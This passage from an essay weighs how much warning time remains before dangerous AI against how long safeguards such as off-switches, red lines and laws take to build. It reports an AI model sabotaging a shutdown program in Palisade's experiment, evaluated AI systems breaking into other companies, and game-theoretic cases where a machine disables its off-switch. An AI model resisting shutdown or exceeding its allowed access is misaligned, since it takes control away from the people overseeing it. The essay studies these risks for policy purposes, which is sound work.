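The philosopher Toby Ord expects the danger to become much easier to see. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, he argues that people now have to extrapolate to understand why advanced AI could be dangerous, but if progress is gradual, they will later only need to look at what existing systems can do. Leaders who believe that their own families and countries are threatened may then act out of self-preservation. California's freeway ban is a small example of acting on a visible danger, since the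 regulator could see that cars were driving into construction zones without any theory of AI. But a danger that everyone can see may also be close, so the agreement Ord hopes for could come when little time is left to prepare.

### Etzioni in 2026

At an event near Seattle in early 2026, Etzioni said that AI agents, programs that carry out tasks as well as answer questions, "are still tools," according to GeekWire. He rejected Microsoft executive Mustafa Suleyman's claim that a new digital species was being born. He also complained that an agent could save him an hour and a half on one request but produce garbage on a nearly identical one.

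By August, Etzioni was writing about agents with more alarm. Over about two weeks, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had disclosed that AI systems they were evaluating had broken into other companies. In his GeekWire column, Etzioni wrote that the more capable AI gets, the more can go wrong, and that "none of this requires superintelligence". He does not trust alignment to solve the problem, because he calculates that a system that behaves well 99.9 percent of the time would still commit thousands of violations a day across millions of tasks. He wants limits on what an agent can reach, enforced by software that the agent does not control. He still thinks people can control AI, and says that extreme objections to off-switches treat AI as omnipotent.

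In October, Etzioni debated the risks with Max Tegmark, whose book he had cited in 2020. According to the summary in *Etzioni on AI* (Etzioni, 2026), they disagreed about whether OpenAI's incident was rogue AI or human error. Both thought that AI companies cannot be left to regulate themselves, and that an AI system should have only the access its task requires.

Neither the August column nor GeekWire's report of the earlier talk mentions the canaries. Etzioni does not accept Russell's argument in either piece. He wants to act now because of how present-day agents behave, and he had already called for an off-switch in 2017. But in 2020 he said there would be ample time to design off-switches after a canary collapsed, and he now wants them in place for systems that already exist.

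### The time that remains

Estimates of L vary widely because people disagree about when it will end. The Week cites a survey of 2,778 AI researchers who gave a 50 percent chance that AI would outperform people at every task by 2047. Counting from March 2023, that makes L about 24 years. But the survey dates from 2023, before most of the results described above. In *AI 2027*, a scenario that the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, AI takes over AI research and reaches superintelligence by the end of 2027, which would make L less than five years.

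Both figures may be too long, because L ends when AI is dangerous enough to need the safeguards, which could happen before AI reaches human level. If the break-ins disclosed in July 2026 count as that level of danger, L was a little over three years for the safeguards that would have stopped them. Waiting for the first canary would have been safe only if people could have built those safeguards in that time.

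Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, give the main argument for expecting more time. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between what AI can do in a laboratory and how much people rely on it. Reliance changes slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous, because organisations have to test the technology and rearrange their work around it. Factories took about 40 years to get the full benefit of electricity. The paper also cites a finding that 40 percent of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. Waymo has spread slowly too. It began as Google's driverless car project in 2009 and took 17 years to reach 14 cities.

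In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), which they wrote with Rishi Bommasani, they call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but still think human and organisational change will set the pace of its effects. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but do not assume that this leads to superintelligence. One reason for doubt is the "growing chasm" they see between AI's performance on tasks whose results are easy to verify and on open-ended ones.

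People who expect a shorter L think that AI research could escape these delays. In CBS News' *AI risks* (2026), Kokotajlo and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton discuss the danger of AI teaching itself to become smarter. An AI company can use its newest model in its own laboratory without waiting for customers, hospitals or transport regulators. Much of the research is also programming, and AI tends to be stronger at work whose results a computer can check. Choosing which experiments to run is more open-ended and could still slow the research.

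Slow adoption lengthens L mainly for dangers that grow with wide use, such as hospitals or banks relying on AI they do not understand. It protects less against a system that becomes dangerous while its developer is still testing it, as in the break-ins of 2026.

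## How long preparation takes and whether it can be done early

Even a short warning is enough if people can build the safeguards quickly. Etzioni thought that after a canary collapsed there would be "ample time" for robust off-switches and red lines that AI must not cross. Researchers have worked on off-switches for at least ten years, and governments have discussed red lines for autonomous weapons for thirteen, but neither job is finished.

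### Off-switches

Etzioni argued in 2017 that machines have no goals of their own, which would mean they have no reason to interfere with an off-switch. Stuart Russell answers that almost any task gives them a reason, because "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". He and three co-authors, including Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, looked for a design that would remove that reason. Their paper, *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), describes a robot whose only aim is to do what is best for a person, but which is unsure what that is.

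The robot is considering an action whose value to the person is U, which is positive if the action is good for her and negative if it is bad. The robot can act without asking, which is worth E[U], the average value it expects. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can propose the action and wait, leaving the person free to press the off-switch. If she is rational and knows U, she will allow the action when U is positive and stop it when U is negative. Waiting is therefore worth E[max(U, 0)], and

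E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0).

The inequality holds because max(U, 0) is never less than U and never less than 0. So waiting is at least as good as the other two options, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could turn out to be either good or bad. Suppose the robot sees a 70 percent chance that the action is worth 10 and a 30 percent chance that it is worth −10. Acting at once is worth 4 on average, while waiting is worth 7 because the person will block the action if it is bad.

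The result depends on the person judging well. If she makes the wrong choice a fraction q of the time, waiting in this example is worth 7 − 10q, and the robot does better by disabling the switch once q exceeds 30 percent. If the robot were 99 percent sure that the action was good, disabling the switch would be better once her error rate was just over 1 percent. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car that should not offer an off-switch to the toddler it is taking to preschool. Designers cannot solve this problem by making the robot as unsure as possible, because it could not then choose useful actions.

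A more demanding assumption is that the robot already aims at the person's good. Nobody knows how to guarantee that for a powerful AI system, and doing so would solve much of the alignment problem. The model also assumes that the robot can learn what the person wants only from her decision. If it had another source, the robot might disable the switch, find out what it needed to know and then decide for itself.

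Later research has made the result look more fragile. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends it to any pattern of machine beliefs and human mistakes, and describes the original paper's assumptions about both as typically unrealistic. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), Garber, Subramani and colleagues let the machine know things that the person does not. They found that even a machine helping a perfectly rational person sometimes does best by avoiding shutdown, since she may stop a good action whose benefits she cannot see. Letting the two communicate a little can make the machine defer to her less. Uncertainty still matters in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), where a machine dealing with an imperfectly rational person leaves its switch alone only if it is uncertain about what she wants.

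Developers do not build today's language models like the robot in these papers, so the theorems have little direct bearing on them. In 2025 Palisade Research gave several models a series of maths problems and warned them that the computer would shut down before they had finished. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown program in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 when the researchers told it to allow the shutdown. Nobody had programmed o3 to protect itself. The experiment was artificial, and the researchers could have stopped the computer at any time, so it does not show that people have lost control of present systems. But it is evidence against treating a reliable off-switch as routine engineering.

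### Red lines

In September 2025 more than 200 prominent people, including Nobel laureates and former heads of state, launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines during the UN General Assembly. They asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on what AI must never do or be used for. The bans they suggested included giving AI control of nuclear weapons and letting AI systems copy themselves without human approval. Russell's research centre at Berkeley was one of the organisers.

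Governments have adopted a few red lines of their own. Since February 2025 the European Union has banned certain uses of AI, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour and manipulating people in ways that cause serious harm. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, though not in a treaty.

These rules mostly restrict what people may do with AI. A rule against an AI system copying itself is harder to enforce, because someone has to be able to detect the copying and stop it. Red lines for the behaviour of AI systems therefore depend on the same technical work as off-switches, and passing a law is not enough to put them in place.

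### Preparation by December 2026

METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI, has assessed how far the technical work has come at Anthropic, a leading AI company. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour by its models was low. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) concludes that this was probably right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. The METR reviewers gave less credit to the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but made no redactions.

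Safety that comes from limited capabilities will not last if the models keep improving. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a security blog, notes that the company had already raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists several limitations, including that models might have stronger hidden abilities than the company believes and might recognise tests more often than it thinks.

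Counting from the off-switch game in 2016, the technical part of the preparation time P has taken ten years and is not finished. This figure probably overstates the difficulty, because few researchers worked on the problem at first and they had no systems like today's to study.

Laws have clearer start and end dates.

| Rules | Start | In force | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, banned uses | April 2021 | February 2025 | 3 years 9 months |
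| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | April 2021 | August 2025 | 4 years 3 months |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | April 2021 | August 2026 as passed; December 2027 under a proposed delay | 5 years 3 months; 6 years 7 months |
| California, SB 53 | January 2025 | January 2026 | 1 year |
| New York, RAISE Act | March 2025 | January 2027 | 1 year 10 months |
| UN, autonomous weapons | November 2013 | No rules yet | 13 years so far |

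Each period starts with the formal proposal, except the UN's, which starts with the decision to begin talks. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the delay for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring. For AI built into regulated products, it proposed waiting until August 2028.

The American state laws were quick partly because they demand much less. According to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026), developers with over $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. California has similar requirements but allows 15 days for most reports. Neither law requires a developer to prove that its models are aligned. California's law was also a second attempt, and it took almost two years counting from February 2024, when legislators introduced the first bill, which the governor later vetoed.

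The UN talks on autonomous weapons show how slow an international agreement can be when military powers resist it. In November 2026 governments agreed to start developing rules and gave experts two years to draft a text, but left open whether it would be legally binding (The Science Diplomat, *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*, November 2026). Even if the experts finish on time, the process will have taken 15 years.

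This record suggests that legislation takes one to seven years and that the technical work takes at least ten at the pace of the past decade. It does not establish that preparation as a whole takes decades. That estimate is most plausible for a binding international agreement, though other treaties might be easier than one on weapons. But waiting can fail even if preparation takes less than decades. If the warning time L was only a little over three years, as the break-ins of 2026 suggest, the two state laws are the only ones in the table that legislators could have completed in time, and those laws would not have stopped the break-ins.

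### Work on the wrong systems

A long preparation time is a reason to start early only if early work is useful. Toby Ord, who takes the danger seriously, warned in 2014 that much early work might not be useful. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, he compares planning for distant threats to being nearsighted. A researcher might spend ten years on the wrong risk or the wrong approach, or on something that others would have done anyway. Ord thought it quite plausible that research on a specific risk in 2014 was worth less than a tenth of what the same research would be worth later.

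The off-switch game is partly an example of this problem, since the language models that now raise the question work differently from its robot. But some research carried over surprisingly well. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind taught a simulated robot to do a backflip by asking people about 900 times which of two short clips looked better. OpenAI later used the same method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, to make its language models follow instructions and to help train ChatGPT. The method made those models far more useful as products, so this safety research may also have shortened the warning time.

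The earlier example, in which L and P are each equally likely to be 5, 10 or 20 years, shows how much wasted effort matters. Waiting failed in three of the nine cases, and a fully useful ten-year head start reduced that to one. If early years are worth only half as much, ten of them count as five, and the safeguards are late whenever L + 5 is less than P. That happens in two cases, when P is 20 years and L is either 5 or 10.

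The head start now prevents one in nine failures instead of two in nine. With the 10 percent risk assumed earlier, it lowers the chance of disaster by about 1.1 percentage points, half as much as before. At Ord's figure of a tenth, ten years of early work count as one year and prevent no failures in this example. The case for early research therefore depends on how much of it will still be useful and how long the whole job takes.

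Ord's estimate depended on his assumption that most of the risk from AI lay 25 to 35 years ahead. The less time remains, the less likely researchers are to misjudge the problem. His argument supported waiting more strongly in 2014 than it does in 2026, when researchers can experiment on systems that may resemble the dangerous ones. He also accepted that some research has to start early because each stage depends on the one before, as builders must finish one storey of a skyscraper before starting the next. He was less certain about this than about his other points, and noted that examples from business suggested a lead of only a couple of years.

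### Work that keeps its value

Ord thought that early effort could be worth ten times as much as later effort if it went into finding the right direction or getting more people to work on the problem. Training, money and political influence are useful whichever technology turns out to be dangerous. In another essay, *Broad Timelines*, he argues that nobody can pin down when AI will transform the world and that people should allow for this uncertainty when planning their work together.

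Early preparation can help even when it is partly aimed at the wrong target, as with the EU AI Act. The Commission's 2021 proposal sorted AI mainly by use and had no special rules for general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT. Legislators added them during the negotiations, when they already had a bill, a legal definition of AI and officials who understood the subject. METR, which began in 2022 as a small evaluation team at another non-profit, also benefited from starting early. It already existed when GPT-4 came out and could change its tests as models improved.

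Building a movement has risks. Ord warned that a group that grows too fast may lose its original values or collapse. People worried about the safety of advanced AI helped found OpenAI in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021, and both companies now build some of the most capable models. Their founders would say that careful developers should lead the field, but critics can reasonably reply that early concern about AI helped bring the danger sooner.

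### Leaving the work to later AI

Another reason to wait is that future AI might do the work faster. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) consider this objection to preparing for the problems that very rapid technological progress could cause. The objection is that other preparations will not matter if superintelligence is badly misaligned, and that an aligned superintelligence can solve the other problems for us. They accept this for some kinds of work. For example, if AI will soon make drug discovery much faster, the benefit of searching for new drugs by hand today is mostly limited to the short period before that happens.

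The objection makes an exception for alignment, because people cannot safely rely on superintelligence to work out how to make superintelligence reliable. They could instead use weaker AI systems for alignment research, as AI companies already do. But they would still have to check the results, and similar systems would be speeding up the rest of AI research. If both kinds of research sped up equally, L would shrink along with P.

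AI will not speed up some kinds of preparation much. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that governments may take years to negotiate treaties and set up institutions however good their AI advisers are, and that people need time to learn enough to make sensible decisions. Suppose a safeguard needs ten years of research followed by four years of legislation. If AI makes the research ten times faster but leaves the legislation unchanged, the total falls from 14 years to 5, four of which are spent on legislation. It would make sense to start on the institutions now and leave some of the research until later.

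MacAskill and Moorhouse also argue that some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will benefit from breaking them. The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20 percent of the power and resources from superintelligence over a 20 percent chance of getting all of them. Once one country has won, it has no reason to share. The example assumes that each side would trust the other to keep its word, which may be the hardest part of such a deal.

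### Preparing now and acting on signs

Anyone who prepares now but saves limits on AI development for later needs warning signs that come early enough to be useful. To find such signs, Cremer and Whittlestone ask experts what today's methods cannot do, and treat overcoming each limitation as a milestone that AI would have to reach. The experts then draw a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from one milestone to another wherever progress on the first would allow progress on the second. A milestone is a canary, or early warning sign, if many arrows lead out of it or if it is a bottleneck on the way to something important.

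Cremer and Whittlestone tried this for human-level AI, using interviews with 25 experts in fields such as computer science and neuroscience. They drew the graph themselves, so they present it only as an illustration. They identified three candidate canaries from it. The first was flexible memory, the ability to store, reuse and update knowledge. The second was the ability to reason about things that cannot be observed directly, such as a person's intentions. The third was the ability to represent the separate elements of a situation and recombine them. They thought this third ability might underlie grammar and mathematical reasoning.

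Cremer and Whittlestone's canaries are abilities that other achievements might depend on, whereas most of Etzioni's are finished achievements, such as an AI doctor. Their canaries should therefore give more warning, but they are harder to recognise. Anyone could see that language models had learned to write grammatical sentences, but it took specialised research even to investigate how the models represented the elements of a sentence. Cremer and Whittlestone suggest setting a low threshold for what counts as a canary, because they consider some false alarms less harmful than a missed warning. They also admit that their method assumes a delay between a canary and what follows it, and that progress may sometimes be too fast for there to be a delay.

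A warning sign is more useful if people have already decided how to respond to it. A conditional commitment is a promise to take a stated action if a stated sign appears. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to define thresholds for severe risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below them. Anthropic had published a policy of this kind the year before. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards, because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people make weapons of mass destruction. It had specified these safeguards in advance and used them without first establishing that the danger was real.

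Promises to stop have proved harder to keep. Anthropic had made unilateral commitments to slow down or stop development if it could not show that the risks were acceptable, but it dropped them in February 2026. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. Amodei also argues that a responsible company has much more influence over the industry when it is among the leaders. That is a serious argument against pausing alone. But Anthropic already had competitors when it made the commitments, and a promise to stop is of little use if the company drops it whenever stopping would leave it behind.

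Companies also decide for themselves whether a warning sign has appeared. One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI that automates AI research, which could shorten the remaining warning time more than almost anything else. In May 2026 METR (2026) found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk from such automation was very low. In November, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. By then Anthropic had revised the threshold. The models had also reached the top of Anthropic's best tests, which made it harder to tell how close they were to the threshold.

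Laws can make such promises harder to break, but so far they leave companies much freedom. California requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but a developer may weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A legislature could instead write the threshold and the required response into law, and have an independent body decide when a model has crossed the threshold. Judging by the laws passed so far, that would take at least a year or two, so legislators would have to start before the warning sign appeared.
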